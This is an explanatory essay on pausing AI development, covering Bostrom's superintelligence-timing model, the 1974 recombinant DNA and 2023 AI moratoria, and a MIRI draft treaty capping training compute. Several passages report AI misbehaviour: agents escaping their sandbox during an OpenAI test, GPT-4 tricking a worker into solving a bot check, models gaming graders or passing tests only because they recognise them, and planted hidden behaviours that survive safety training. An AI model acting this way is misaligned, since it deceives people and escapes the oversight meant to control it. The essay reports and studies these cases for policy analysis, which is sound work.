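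Much of this dispute depends on how long a delay could last. The world could leave the work to people if it could sustain a delay for thirty years, but if it can manage only a year or two, enhanced humans will not arrive in time, and refusing to use AI would waste most of the pause. A short pause with AI help would probably help most with faults that people can check, such as misuse of passwords outside a sandbox. The benefit is much less clear for a model that hides its aims, which is the case that worries MIRI most.

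### A study that could measure the effect

Anthropic could answer part of the question with models it already has. It could apply the safety training it used in November to the model underlying Mythos 5, taken from before that model's own safety training, and apply June's safety training to the model underlying Mythos 5.2. If the older model then behaved as well as Mythos 5.2, the improvement would have come from safety work that a developer could do during a pause in capabilities. If only the newer model behaved well, a pause would have prevented the improvement.

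Measuring the effect of time needs a different experiment. Researchers could deliberately train hidden faults into a set of models, then randomly assign similar teams one, three or twelve months to find and remove them. Every team would have the same number of people and the same computing power per month. Other researchers, who knew the faults, would test the repaired models in ways the teams had never seen, using methods like Højmark and colleagues' invented documents to make the tests harder to recognise. The number of faults left after each period would give a measured rate of safety progress to use in Carlsmith's calculation.

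Anthropic's waiting periods before using or releasing new models could also provide some evidence, but only if the company set their length at random. If it waits longest with the models it worries about most, waiting could appear to make models more dangerous.

No experiment can use a superintelligence, so researchers would have to repeat the study on stronger and stronger models. If each generation needed more months of work to reach the same level of safety, a delay planned around today's models would be too short.

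## Nick Bostrom's model of the cost of waiting

About 170,000 people die every day. If a safe superintelligence could cure disease and ageing, delaying it by a year might mean as many as 62 million preventable deaths. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom (2026), a philosopher who spent much of his career warning about human extinction, weighs those deaths against the danger of launching too early. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. A patient who waits may get a better surgeon, but may also die before the operation.

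Bostrom analyzes the timing from a *person-affecting* view, which counts only the interests of people now alive, whereas an *impersonal* view would also count everyone who might live later. In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he says he would not endorse the person-affecting view all things considered, but thinks it could be one part of a more plausible view.

### Launching now or never

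Suppose people had to launch superintelligence today or never. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left. Bostrom assumes that with it, medicine could hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the launch kills everyone with probability *x*, it still raises life expectancy as long as (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is more than 40, so *x* can be as high as about 97%.

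More generally, let m₀ be the yearly death rate before launch and m₁ the rate after a successful one, and let q₀ and q₁ be the quality of life before and after. Launching now is better than never launching if

**x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁) / (q₁ × m₀)**

If life after launch is twice as good, the limit rises to 98.6%. If superintelligence adds only 20 years to the average life, with no change in quality, the limit drops to 33%. Bostrom warns against reading the 97% as an acceptable risk, because this first model leaves out most of what matters, including the option of launching later.

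### When waiting stops paying

Bostrom next assumes that safety work reduces launch risk at a constant rate *r*. After *t* years the risk is P(t) = P₀e^(−rt), where P₀ is the risk today. Someone alive now can then expect to live for another

**E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t)) / m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − P(t)) / m₁**

years. The first term is the time the person can expect to live before the launch. The second is the chance of living to see it, times the chance that it succeeds, times the 1/m₁ years (here 1,400) that follow. At the best launch date the slope of E(t) is zero. Differentiating, and multiplying through by m₁e^(m₀t), gives

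m₁ − m₀ + (r + m₀) × P(t) = 0

Waiting therefore stops paying once launch risk has fallen to

**P\* = (m₀ − m₁) / (r + m₀)**

With m₀ = 1/40, m₁ = 1/1,400 and *r* = 10% a year, P\* is 0.0243/0.125, or about 19%. At that level, another year of safety work lowers the risk of a failed launch by about 1.9 percentage points. But 2.5% of people die during the year, and four fifths of them, or 2.0% of everyone, would have survived an immediate launch. These two effects almost cancel, and the small difference is the value of the extra year people live before facing the launch risk.

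A starting risk of 50% takes ln(0.5/0.194)/0.1, or about 9.5 years, to fall to P\*. Bostrom's table lists 9.4 years because he has the risk fall by 10% over each full year, which is a continuous rate of 10.5% and lowers P\* from 19.4% to 18.6%. The other waiting times below also follow from his formula.

| Launch risk falls each year by | Starting risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
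| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |

When safety work is slow, P\*, the highest risk at which launching immediately is optimal in the model, is very high. If safety work cuts the risk by 1% a year, P\* is 69%, because deaths during a delay outweigh the small gain in safety. At 50% a year, P\* is only 3.4%, but the risk falls quickly enough to keep the wait short. The longest waits occur when the starting risk is very high and progress is slow but still useful.

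However, the model overstates how many people would die during a short delay. A constant annual death rate of 1/40 gives people an average of 40 remaining years, but it also implies that 2.5% of them, or about 200 million, die in the first year. The real share is about 0.75%, because most people alive today are young enough to have decades left to live. Bostrom's death rate would cut the five-year delay in the earlier calculation based on Carlsmith's figures to about five weeks. In Bostrom's main example, a death rate that stayed at 0.75% would lengthen the wait from 9.5 years to almost 21. The right wait for that example is somewhere in between, because the death rate of today's population will rise as it ages.

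### Discounting, quality of life and risk aversion

Bostrom adds three refinements, one on top of another. The table shows the best delay when launch risk falls by 10% a year.

| What the model includes | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Years of life only | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| Also a 3% yearly discount on the future | 2.6 years | 11.3 years |
| Also life twice as good after launch | Launch now | 6.7 years |
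| Also risk aversion | 1.1 years | 8.4 years |

Discounting lengthens the delay because it shrinks the value of distant centuries far more than the value of the next few decades, which a failed launch would take away. A better life after launch shortens the delay, since each year of waiting postpones the improvement. If the improvement is large enough, discounting also becomes a reason to launch sooner. But with a 3% annual discount rate and 10% annual safety progress, even an infinitely good life after launch would not justify launching at once if the risk of failure were above about 34%.

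Few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining life and dying immediately, so in the last row Bostrom counts each added year as worth a little less than the one before.

The best launch date also differs from person to person. People who are old, ill or poor have less to lose and less time to wait, so giving extra weight to the worst-off favors an earlier launch. Someone who thinks that years beyond about seventy add little to a life would launch much later. Bostrom rejects that view because he thinks it appeals to people due to the illness and loneliness of old age, which he expects a successful launch to cure.

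In this version of the model, developers use safety tests to decide when to launch instead of fixing a date in advance. Nobody knows the starting risk, which could be anything from 1% to 99%. Developers run a test each time safety work has cut the risk by another fifth, and the system fails with a probability equal to its current risk. They launch sooner after passes and wait longer after failures. In one scenario, testing shortens the average wait from 6.3 years to 4.2 and slightly raises the average risk at launch. In another, it doubles the wait from 1.5 years to 3 and cuts the risk from 15% to 11.5%. Testing leaves people alive now better off in both scenarios. The benefit would shrink if models behaved well only because they recognised the tests.

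### Fast to AGI, then a short pause

The model so far assumes that safety improves at a constant rate. Bostrom thinks it would improve fastest just after developers have built AGI but before they deploy it widely. Researchers could then study the actual system under controlled conditions and use it to help with their work. They would solve the easier problems first, so progress would later slow.

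In one set of assumptions, launch risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first 0.3 years after AGI, 25% a year for the next year, 5% a year for five more years, and 2% a year after that. A starting risk of 50% drops to about 26% in the first 1.3 years, but only to about 20% over the following five. Under the model, the best time to launch is before those five years begin.

Time before AGI is worth less than the first year or so after it, so in the model it is often better to reach AGI sooner. Suppose AGI is ten years away at the normal pace, the risk starts at 50%, and safety improves by 5% a year until AGI arrives. The best policy in the model is then to build AGI immediately if possible, pause for 1.3 years and then launch it, an approach Bostrom sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The risk at launch would be about 26%, compared with about 16% if people let the ten years pass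 and then took the same pause. The policy adds ten percentage points of risk in exchange for launching ten years earlier.

These figures understate the harm of hurrying because they include only the loss of the safety work that the skipped years would have produced. In the 2013 racing model that Bostrom co-wrote, teams gain speed by taking fewer precautions, which would also raise the risk that remains when AGI arrives.

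### How a pause could do harm

Bostrom distinguishes three kinds of pause. He prefers that the leading developer pause and use up its lead working on safety, because this needs no new authority and ends when a competitor catches up. A moratorium imposed by one government could last longer, but it could also outlast its purpose or move the work into the armed forces. A well-verified international ban could prevent that move, but it would leave nowhere for development to continue if it became permanent.

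He lists many ways in which a pause, or a campaign for one, could backfire:

- An early pause looks pointless, and people refuse a later one that would have helped. If nobody pauses and no catastrophe follows, people stop listening to those who warned of one.
- Badly written rules add paperwork and slow useful products without reducing the real danger.
- Development continues among less scrupulous developers, in less cooperative countries, in secret or in military programmes.
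- The campaign draws attention to AI's strategic value and intensifies the race. Once states have an agreement, some cheat, or accusations of cheating start a conflict.
- The economy shrinks, hopes for the future fall, and people fight harder over what there is.
- The world remains exposed for longer to dangers that better AI could have reduced.
- Enforcement requires a powerful system of control, which pushes society towards totalitarianism.
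- Chips and algorithms keep improving. The result is a *compute overhang*, a stock of unused computing power that allows a sudden jump when the pause ends, and society has had no practice with the systems in between.
- Some campaigners turn to violence, opinion polarises, and AI companies close ranks against safety researchers.
- A temporary pause becomes permanent.

A commenter on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* objects that many of these describe a pause that failed, and that a proper one would also stop work on algorithms and chips. But governments cannot guarantee a proper pause, so the risk of failure counts against pausing. The earlier formula includes some of that risk as leakage.

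Two of the harms, the system of control and the pause becoming permanent, could come from a pause that worked. Bostrom suggests that a pause could become permanent because the people who decide on a launch are usually neither very old nor very ill, so they may always prefer to wait a few more decades, by which time a new group with the same preference has replaced them. He thinks competition would probably prevent this, unless one state or an international body controlled the decision.

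### Future generations

The model's best delays are short largely because it leaves out people who are not yet alive. One commenter reran it for people willing to give up a tenth of their life expectancy for future generations. With a starting risk of 20% that falls by a tenth each year, the best delay rises from 8 months to 11 years. Everyone alive today could still expect about 1,000 years of life, and the risk at launch would drop from 19% to about 6%.

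A fully impersonal version of the model weighs launch risk against the yearly chance, *m*, that something else destroys civilisation first. The formula becomes P\* = m/(r + m). If *m* is 0.1%, Carlsmith's figure, and safety improves by 10% a year, P\* is about 1%, and a starting risk of 50% justifies waiting 39 years. If safety improves by only 1% a year, the wait is about 170 years. Bostrom had similarly argued in *Astronomical Waste* (2003) that even very long delays could be worthwhile if they made extinction less likely.

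But even this view doesn't require complete safety. *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (Binder, 2021) uses the same trade-off, and Binder was surprised by how easily it could be rational for humanity to accept a risk of a few percent. Binder also worried that selfish developers would accept much higher risks than humanity should, so a better safety method might lead them to launch sooner.

Another objection in the online discussion is about how the model values survivors. Bostrom notes that P can also stand for the share of people who die at launch. The model therefore gives the same score to a 97% chance of killing everyone as to killing 97% of people for certain so that the rest can live for 1,400 years. Most people would find the second deal horrifying, but the first is worse for anyone who cares at all about the future, because the survivors in the second could have descendants.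 Bostrom replies that killing people at random may differ morally from letting technology progress, and that the second deal also leaves a terrible inequality between the dead and the survivors. This explains why someone might reject the second deal, but it gives no reason to accept the first.

How much people care about future generations is an open question. One participant cites a study by Schubert and colleagues in which people asked an unqualified question did not regard human extinction as uniquely bad. Others point to nuclear waste rules designed for centuries ahead. Neither example measures how many years of their own lives people would give up.

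### Long lives and consent

The result depends heavily on the life-extension assumption, though the exact number of years hardly matters once it is large. Bostrom says he picked 1,400 years somewhat arbitrarily, and replacing it with a million moves P\* only from 19% to 20% in the main example. If a successful launch extended life expectancy from 40 years to only 60, P\* would fall to about 7% and the wait would double to 20 years. So a short delay makes sense only if superintelligence would greatly extend most people's lives. Several commenters doubt that most people would benefit, because rich people or powerful states might keep the treatments for themselves.

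Anti-ageing medicine might also arrive without AGI, in which case far fewer people would die during a pause. In the scenario above in which a 50% starting risk justifies a pause of 1.3 years, Bostrom finds that if the death rate fell to its post-launch level before launch, the justified pause would lengthen to 6.3 years, or to 14.9 with a lower discount rate. One commenter complains that he treats this possibility as a side case and never estimates how likely it is.

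The model also treats catastrophe as painless extinction. Some commenters fear worse outcomes, such as a small group using an obedient AI to keep everyone else in servitude. Bostrom, by contrast, notes that a misaligned superintelligence might leave some people alive.

None of these calculations covers who has the right to take the gamble. In *Full speed ahead!*, Haggstrom objects that Bostrom never mentions consent. He wants approval from a solid majority of the world's population before anyone builds superintelligence, though not unanimity, which would amount to a ban. He also doubts that ordinary people would accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in exchange for a thousand years of life, but he offers no survey to support this.

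Bostrom replies that an analysis of the trade-offs can inform a decision no matter who makes it, just as a surgeon's figures can inform a patient's decision. This defends the analysis, but the comparison also supports Haggstrom, because a surgeon may not operate on a patient who refuses. Even a correct calculation of everyone's interests would not give a company permission to act on it.

### Pausing now or later

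Bostrom's case for a late pause depends on the burst of safety progress he expects after AGI. At his assumed rates, a 1.3-year pause at that point would remove 48% of the launch risk. The same pause today, with risk falling by 10% a year, would remove only 13%. All else being equal, the late pause is the better choice unless it is less than about a quarter as likely to happen as a pause today.

*Pausing AI at human level seems harder than pausing ASAP* (Dickens, 2026) gives reasons to think a pause at human level would be much less likely than an immediate one. AI that could do most jobs as well as skilled people would be worth so much money that companies would fight hard against stopping. AI that could speed up safety research could also speed up capabilities research, probably by more, because progress in capabilities is easier to measure. If one person with a good model could do work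 that once took a team of specialists, inspectors would have trouble catching secret projects. And a plan made today might not suit a society that human-level AI had transformed.

Dickens also doubts that the leading company would use its lead to pause. Its leaders would be tempted to underestimate the danger, because stopping would bring a sure loss while the harm from continuing would be uncertain. However, if AI took many people's jobs, the public might demand a pause more strongly than it does now. Dickens hopes the public would do so but does not want to rely on it.

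In their 2025 treaty proposal, Scher and colleagues had already argued against delaying a halt. They point out that nobody can reliably predict when a model will acquire a dangerous ability, so a plan to stop at the last safe moment could miss it. Stopping before anyone trains a dangerous model is also simpler to enforce, because afterwards governments would have to control how people use the model as well as how they train new ones. While governments waited, chips would spread to more places, and states might build secret facilities. Scher and colleagues are also less hopeful about the burst of safety progress, because an early AGI might be too weak to solve alignment quickly.

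The July attack on Hugging Face adds to these objections. Bostrom's late pause assumes that developers can study AGI in controlled conditions before deployment, the dangerous step. But OpenAI's agents escaped during a test, and most of them ran on a model the company did not intend to release. They were also far weaker than the systems Bostrom has in mind. If stronger systems could also escape during testing, much of the risk would come before his pause began.

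The late pause would also need more than one company to take part, because even 1.3 years is much longer than the few months by which any developer now appears to lead. Bostrom accepts that close competition leaves little room for one developer to stop alone. He suggests that the United States and China could suspend large training runs for a fixed period while inspectors check that their biggest AI centres are idle. The two governments would have to prepare those inspections before AGI arrived.

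The two sides therefore differ less in practice than in their slogans. Dickens notes that a pause sought "as soon as possible" may not begin until AI has reached human level, because governments must first agree on it and work out how to enforce it. If the forecasters who expect AI to replace the best human researchers in 2027 are right, even supporters of a late pause would need to start negotiating now. The two sides would still disagree about whether developers should hurry towards AGI in the meantime.

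## The moratoria of 1974 and 2023

In 1974 biologists around the world put off certain experiments in genetic engineering until they could agree on safety rules. In 2023 thousands of people asked AI companies for a similar halt of at least six months, but no leading company agreed. The Future of Life Institute, the non-profit behind the 2023 appeal, cited the biologists as a precedent in its *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023).

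### The recombinant DNA moratorium

Recombinant DNA is DNA that scientists have joined from different organisms. In 1971 Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford planned to put genes from SV40, a monkey virus that can cause tumours, into the bacterium *E. coli*. Because *E. coli* lives in the human gut, the cancer researcher Robert Pollack worried that the altered bacteria might spread cancer-causing genes to people. Berg was indignant, according to Distillations' *An Absolute Good?* (2025), but dropped the experiment. In 1973 Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer made the technique much easier. Scientists began phoning Berg for materials to do what he called "some kind of horror experiment", often without considering the risks.

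Biologists at a conference that summer asked the National Academy of Sciences to examine the hazards, and Berg chaired the committee it set up. In July 1974 he and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to defer two types of experiment (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*). One type would give bacteria a new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. The signatories only urged scientists to weigh carefully any plans for a third and much larger group of experiments, which put animal DNA into bacteria. They admitted that they were acting on "potential rather than demonstrated risk". They also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder, to start testing the hazards, and called for an international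 meeting early the next year.

*The recombinant DNA controversy* (Berg and Singer, 1995) reports that everyone observed the halt, though nobody had the power to enforce it worldwide. Berg and Singer had both helped to organise the response, but *The Asilomar Conference* (Grace, 2015), a study for MIRI, reaches the same conclusion. *Asilomar Conference on Laboratory Precautions When Conducting Recombinant DNA Research* (Peterson, 2010) describes some of the outside help the organisers had. Britain's Medical Research Council effectively banned the deferred experiments, and one supplier of DNA-cutting enzymes enclosed a notice telling customers not to use them for such work.

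In February 1975, about 150 people, mostly molecular biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California. Some refused to call any experiment hazardous because they feared this would make the halt permanent. By Berg's account, the debate changed when someone suggested estimating the risk of each type of experiment and matching the precautions to it. Sydney Brenner, a British biologist, proposed breeding bacteria that could not survive outside a laboratory. On the last evening, lawyers warned the scientists that they could be personally liable for an accident.

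Participants at the meeting agreed that most work could go ahead under one of four levels of containment, from ordinary laboratory hygiene to airlocks and compulsory showers. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) still ruled out experiments with DNA from highly pathogenic organisms, toxin genes, or cultures of more than ten litres that could make harmful products.

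In June 1976 the NIH turned these principles into detailed guidelines. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* explains that the guidelines assigned each experiment a physical containment level, from P1 to P4, and a biological one, from EK1 to EK3. At EK2, scientists had to use bacteria so weak that only one in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory. The NIH paid for most of this research and could withhold money from anyone who broke the rules. It relaxed the rules as evidence of safety accumulated, and by 1995 most recombinant DNA experiments were unregulated.

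### What the halt cost and whether it was needed

Sources differ on how long the halt lasted. Distillations reports that the NIH adopted interim rules the day after Asilomar, which let federally funded work resume after seven months. Peterson says scientists observed the moratorium until the 1976 guidelines, almost two years after the letter. Either way, the halt delayed some research, including part of the polio work of David Baltimore, one of the signatories. By 1976 an adviser was warning the NIH's director that scientists were "close to mutiny".

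The publicity led to further delays. In July 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, voted for a three-month halt, and Harvard and MIT suspended their P3 research. Time's *Doomsday* reports that the council let the work resume the following February, so the halt lasted about seven months. Members of Congress had introduced 16 bills by 1978, but none passed. Berg complained that the politics left him hardly any time for research. Patients probably lost little from the original moratorium, because few useful products arrived until the mid-1980s, and Berg and Singer attribute that wait to unexpected technical difficulties.

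James Watson, who co-discovered DNA's structure, signed the 1974 letter but soon called the moratorium "a silly emotional response". In *Dangers in the lab?*, Watson recalls arguing that nobody should regulate a risk without a quantitative estimate of it, especially when the benefits were plain. He and the geneticist Joshua Lederberg warned that such rules could bring police into the laboratory (Xconomy's *Amid Gene Editing Worry, A Return To Biotech’s 1st “Asilomar Moment”*, 2015). According to Grace, Watson, Lederberg and Cohen, whose work had made the technique easy, voted against the final statement.

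The critics turned out to be right that the danger was small. Berg and Singer concede this, since scientists had done millions of experiments by 1995 with no documented harm to public health. People still disagree about whether biologists could have known this in 1975. Watson's rule would also forbid precautions against any unprecedented accident, because nobody can measure how often such an accident happens.

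But if the experiments were harmless, the 1974 moratorium cannot have prevented a disaster. It is good evidence that researchers can stop and start again, but not that stopping makes a dangerous technology safer. Grace also points out that the weakened bacteria proved hardier than their designers believed. If the danger had been real, the precautions would have worked less well than expected.

### The letter of March 2023

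On 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The institute wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include every key developer, and wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the companies refused. It described an "out-of-control race" to build systems that even their creators could not understand or reliably control, and warned of mass propaganda and job losses. OpenAI had written that developers might at some point need to limit the growth of training compute, and the institute replied, "That point is now."

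The letter collected 31,810 signatures. The Decoder named Elon Musk, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and three DeepMind employees among the first signatories. Some early signatures were fake, which the institute blamed on people sharing the letter online before its planned release. The chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not sign.

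Sam Altman said in April that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time, though the company kept improving GPT-4. Google announced in May that it was training Gemini, and in December reported that the largest version beat GPT-4 on most tests. In July Anthropic released Claude 2, Meta released Llama 2, and Musk announced his own AI company, xAI.

The companies also did some of the safety work that the institute wanted. In July, seven of them promised the White House that they would have outsiders test their models before release, and in September Anthropic published a policy requiring stricter safeguards for more capable models. The companies began this work without a pause, though it is unclear how much more a pause would have achieved.

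### A use for the time

Many critics asked what anyone would do with six months. Amodei still thinks this was a good objection in 2023. The models of that time could not act coherently as agents or carry out significant deception or cyberattacks, so studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He calls today's models "an almost endless gold mine of insight".

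For alignment research, his explanation is largely convincing. Agents that leave their sandboxes and models that work out what their grader wants appeared in later, more capable systems. Still, researchers had something to study in 2023. OpenAI had already documented that GPT-4, with prompting, could trick a human worker into solving a test meant to keep out bots. In January 2024, Anthropic researchers showed that standard safety training often failed to remove hidden bad behaviour from models of that generation. They had planted the behaviour themselves, so the experiment could not show whether it would arise naturally, but the work was useful and did not need a stronger model.

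Amodei's explanation does not cover the Future of Life Institute's other proposals, which included outside audits, tracking of large computing clusters, new regulators and liability for harm. None of these required a model that could deceive anyone. The embedded evaluators he now wants in every frontier company are a form of the independent oversight the institute asked for in 2023, and companies could have started admitting them then. Six months would not have been enough to put all the proposals in place. The institute expected the governance measures to take longer and hoped a pause would create the political will for them.

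A further problem with waiting for more informative models is that next year's will probably always be more informative than this year's, so someone could use the same reasoning in 2026 to put off a slowdown until 2028. Amodei avoids this by adding his 6-to-12-month forecast of catastrophic damage, so his case for acting now depends on both that forecast and the quality of today's models as research subjects.

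### Compute overhang

Another objection was compute overhang, the build-up of unused computing power that Bostrom counts among the possible harms of a pause. OpenAI had raised it in the same February 2023 statement that the institute quoted. It would lead to a sudden jump in four steps:

1. A rule stops large training runs, but companies keep buying chips and chip makers keep improving them.
2. Researchers keep improving algorithms, which they can test in small experiments.
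3. When the pause ends, a developer puts all the new chips and methods into one training run.
4. The resulting model is much stronger than the last one.

Suppose the computing power available for the largest run grows fourfold each year, and better algorithms make the same computing power go three times as far each year. These rates are illustrative. The first run after the pause would then exceed the last run before it by the following factors:

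| Length of pause | More computing power only | Better algorithms as well |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 2 | 3.5 |
| 1 year | 4 | 12 |
| 2 years | 16 | 144 |

The objection was weak against the pause the institute proposed, because a jump of two to three and a half times is, by most estimates, far smaller than the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4. The objection is much stronger against a pause of several years.

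Even then, developers would have no more computing power after the pause than they would have had on the same date without one. An overhang can cancel much of the delay, but it does not by itself make superintelligence arrive earlier than it would have. The harm comes from skipping intermediate models, whose smaller failures could have served as warnings.

One reply is that companies would buy fewer chips during a pause, since they buy many of them for training. If computing power only doubled each year, it would grow 4-fold over a two-year pause instead of 16-fold. This would help most in a long pause with no fixed end. In a six-month pause, companies would have little reason to cancel orders, and they would need many of the chips anyway to run existing models for customers.

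The other reply is that development could resume gradually. After a two-year pause, regulators might start with the old limit on training runs and double it every three months. If the stock of chips kept growing fourfold a year, the limit would take another two years to catch up, and developers could train and test models of every size along the way. The NIH loosened its rules in roughly this way, starting with strict ones in 1976 and relaxing them over the years. But the NIH controlled the researchers' funding, while an AI regulator would have to hold back companies with their own money and a large stock of unused chips.

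### Why one halt held

The AI pause had the advantage of involving fewer actors. Only a handful of companies could have trained a model beyond GPT-4 in 2023, whereas Watson thought that recombinant DNA "needed only a child's mind to master". But the biologists had the advantage of knowing one another and relying on the same few funders. *Case studies of self-governance to reduce technology risk*, from the Center on Long-Term Risk, lists a small field and the support of gatekeepers among the conditions that make voluntary restraint more likely. The people who asked for the halt in 1974 also included those who most wanted to do the experiments, while most of the 2023 signatories were asking others to stop.

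Far more money was at stake in 2023. Berg's laboratory had spent tens of thousands of dollars on safety modifications, while Microsoft had reportedly committed $10 billion to OpenAI two months before the letter. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025) describes the disputes that arose in the 1970s as scientists began to see commercial uses for gene cloning, and Stanford sought a patent on the technique during the moratorium, but no company yet had a product to lose. Commercial interests were already involved in AI by 2023, and Berg, according to Grace, thinks scientists need to reach an understanding with the public before that happens.

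Detection should have been easier for AI too, at least physically. A training run beyond GPT-4 needed thousands of specialised chips, whereas a biologist could have done a forbidden experiment on an ordinary laboratory bench. But a company could profit from a model without telling anyone how it had made it, while an academic gains little from a result that cannot be published. OpenAI had not disclosed how much compute it used for GPT-4, so outsiders had no exact threshold to check. The biologists' openness also limited what their moratorium could cover. They left biological weapons off the agenda at Asilomar, and governments dealt with those in the Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect the following month (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025, *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*).

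The conditions for restarting also differed. In 1974 scientists agreed to wait until they had evaluated the hazards better or found adequate ways to contain them, and they had a meeting planned to decide this. The 2023 letter called for a pause of at least six months and for safety protocols that would make AI systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt", a standard that nobody knew how to meet. A company that agreed could not tell whether it would be stopping for six months or indefinitely. The biologists had also feared a permanent halt, and they overcame that fear by letting the safest experiments resume first. In its 2025 statement on superintelligence, the institute replaced the fixed period with conditions but did not specify who would decide whether they had been met.

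## A draft treaty to halt superintelligence

In November 2025, four MIRI researchers (Aaron Scher, David Abecassis, Peter Barnett and Brian Abeyta) published a draft treaty that would stop everyone from building superintelligence, possibly for decades. Its fifteen articles borrow from nuclear, chemical and naval arms control. Scher and colleagues call many of its numbers best guesses that negotiators would have to revise.

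The treaty limits the computing power used to train models, because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. The draft defines superintelligence as AI capable enough to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, which inspectors could hardly test. But it presumes that anyone who trains a model above the limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence, so inspectors need to prove only that the training took place.

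### Who joins and who decides

The United States and China would sign the treaty first and then bring in other countries. The two would form an Executive Council, which could act only when both agreed. A technical body would approve training runs, track chips and update the limits. In an emergency, its director-general could change a limit at once, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it. The council could admit more members, but until it did, the two governments would control the rules for every other country.

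Those countries would still have a strong reason to join, because only members could own or make AI chips. Non-members would also need the technical body's permission to buy ordinary chips made with 28-nanometre or newer technology, including the processors in most modern phones and computers. Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips, but its disputed status makes it difficult for it to sign. Scher and colleagues suggest that Taiwan accept inspections without signing, as it already does under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

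### Limits on training and chips

The treaty sorts new training runs into three bands:

- Below 10²² FLOP, anyone may train a model without permission.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, developers must show the technical body their code and data in advance, use only approved techniques, and get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site.
- Above 10²⁴ FLOP, training is illegal unless the technical body makes an exception.

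A separate limit of 10²³ FLOP applies to further training of models that existed before the treaty. Governments can't recall models that people have already downloaded, but they can try to stop people from improving them much.

New models would have to use less training compute than many existing ones. The first two estimates below come from Scher and colleagues, and the others from Epoch AI's *Models over 1e25 FLOP*, which labels its figure for Claude Opus 4 speculative.

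| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Multiple of the 10²⁴ limit |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3 × 10²⁴ | 3 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 5 × 10²⁴ | 5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.4 × 10²⁵ | 34 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.5 × 10²⁶ | 150 |

By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above the proposed limit. About 30 models trained by 2025 exceeded 10²⁵ FLOP, according to MIRI's *Summary* (2026). Epoch AI projects that the number of models above 10²⁶ FLOP will grow from a few in 2025 to more than 200 by 2030.

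People could keep using all the models that existed when the treaty took effect. They could also keep developing AI for specific purposes such as medical diagnosis, drug discovery and self-driving cars, and the technical body could allow some of this work to exceed 10²⁴ FLOP. Companies would still own their chips. The main loss would be future general-purpose models and whatever they might have done for medicine or the economy.

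To track large training runs, the treaty requires every group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s to be housed at a monitored site. Sixteen H100s, which are AI chips made by Nvidia, cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect very few individuals.

An H100 can perform up to 989 trillion operations a second at 16-bit precision, so 16 of them can perform up to about 1.6 × 10¹⁶. Real training runs use only part of this capacity. At 40% utilisation, the 16 chips perform 6.3 × 10¹⁵ operations a second and take 1.6 million seconds, or 18 days, to reach 10²² FLOP. Reaching 10²⁴ FLOP takes a hundred times as long, or five years. Scher and colleagues get shorter times because they assume 50% utilisation and 8-bit precision, which doubles a chip's speed. The last two rows also use their assumptions.

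| Chips | Time to 10²² FLOP | Time to 10²³ FLOP | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 H100s, 40% utilisation, 16-bit | 18 days | 6 months | 5 years |
| 16 H100s, 50% utilisation, 8-bit | 7 days | 10 weeks | 2 years |
| 1,000 H100s | 3 hours | 28 hours | 12 days |
| 100,000 H100s | 100 seconds | 17 minutes | 3 hours |

An unmonitored group of sixteen chips is therefore poorly suited to breaking the main limit, but it could be used to break the limit on further training in ten weeks to six months. This would be harder with the largest models, since training a model usually takes several times as much memory as running it. Scher and colleagues accept that negotiators might have to lower the limit on unmonitored groups to eight chips, but groups of fewer than 100 chips are already hard to find.

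### Limits on research

A cap on computing power becomes less effective as researchers find ways to train equally capable models with less compute. Scher and colleagues assume that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a developer in five years could match the performance of a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP to train today with 10²⁴ / 3⁵, or about 4 × 10²¹ FLOP. That is below the threshold for reporting a training run, and 16 H100s at 40% utilisation could complete it in about a week.

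The treaty would therefore restrict four kinds of research: better ways of training general-purpose AI, ways of training across scattered sites, better manufacturing of AI chips, and more efficient chip designs. The technical body would prohibit some of this work and supervise the rest. Scher and colleagues also worry about sudden jumps in efficiency, citing an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of progress at the usual rate.

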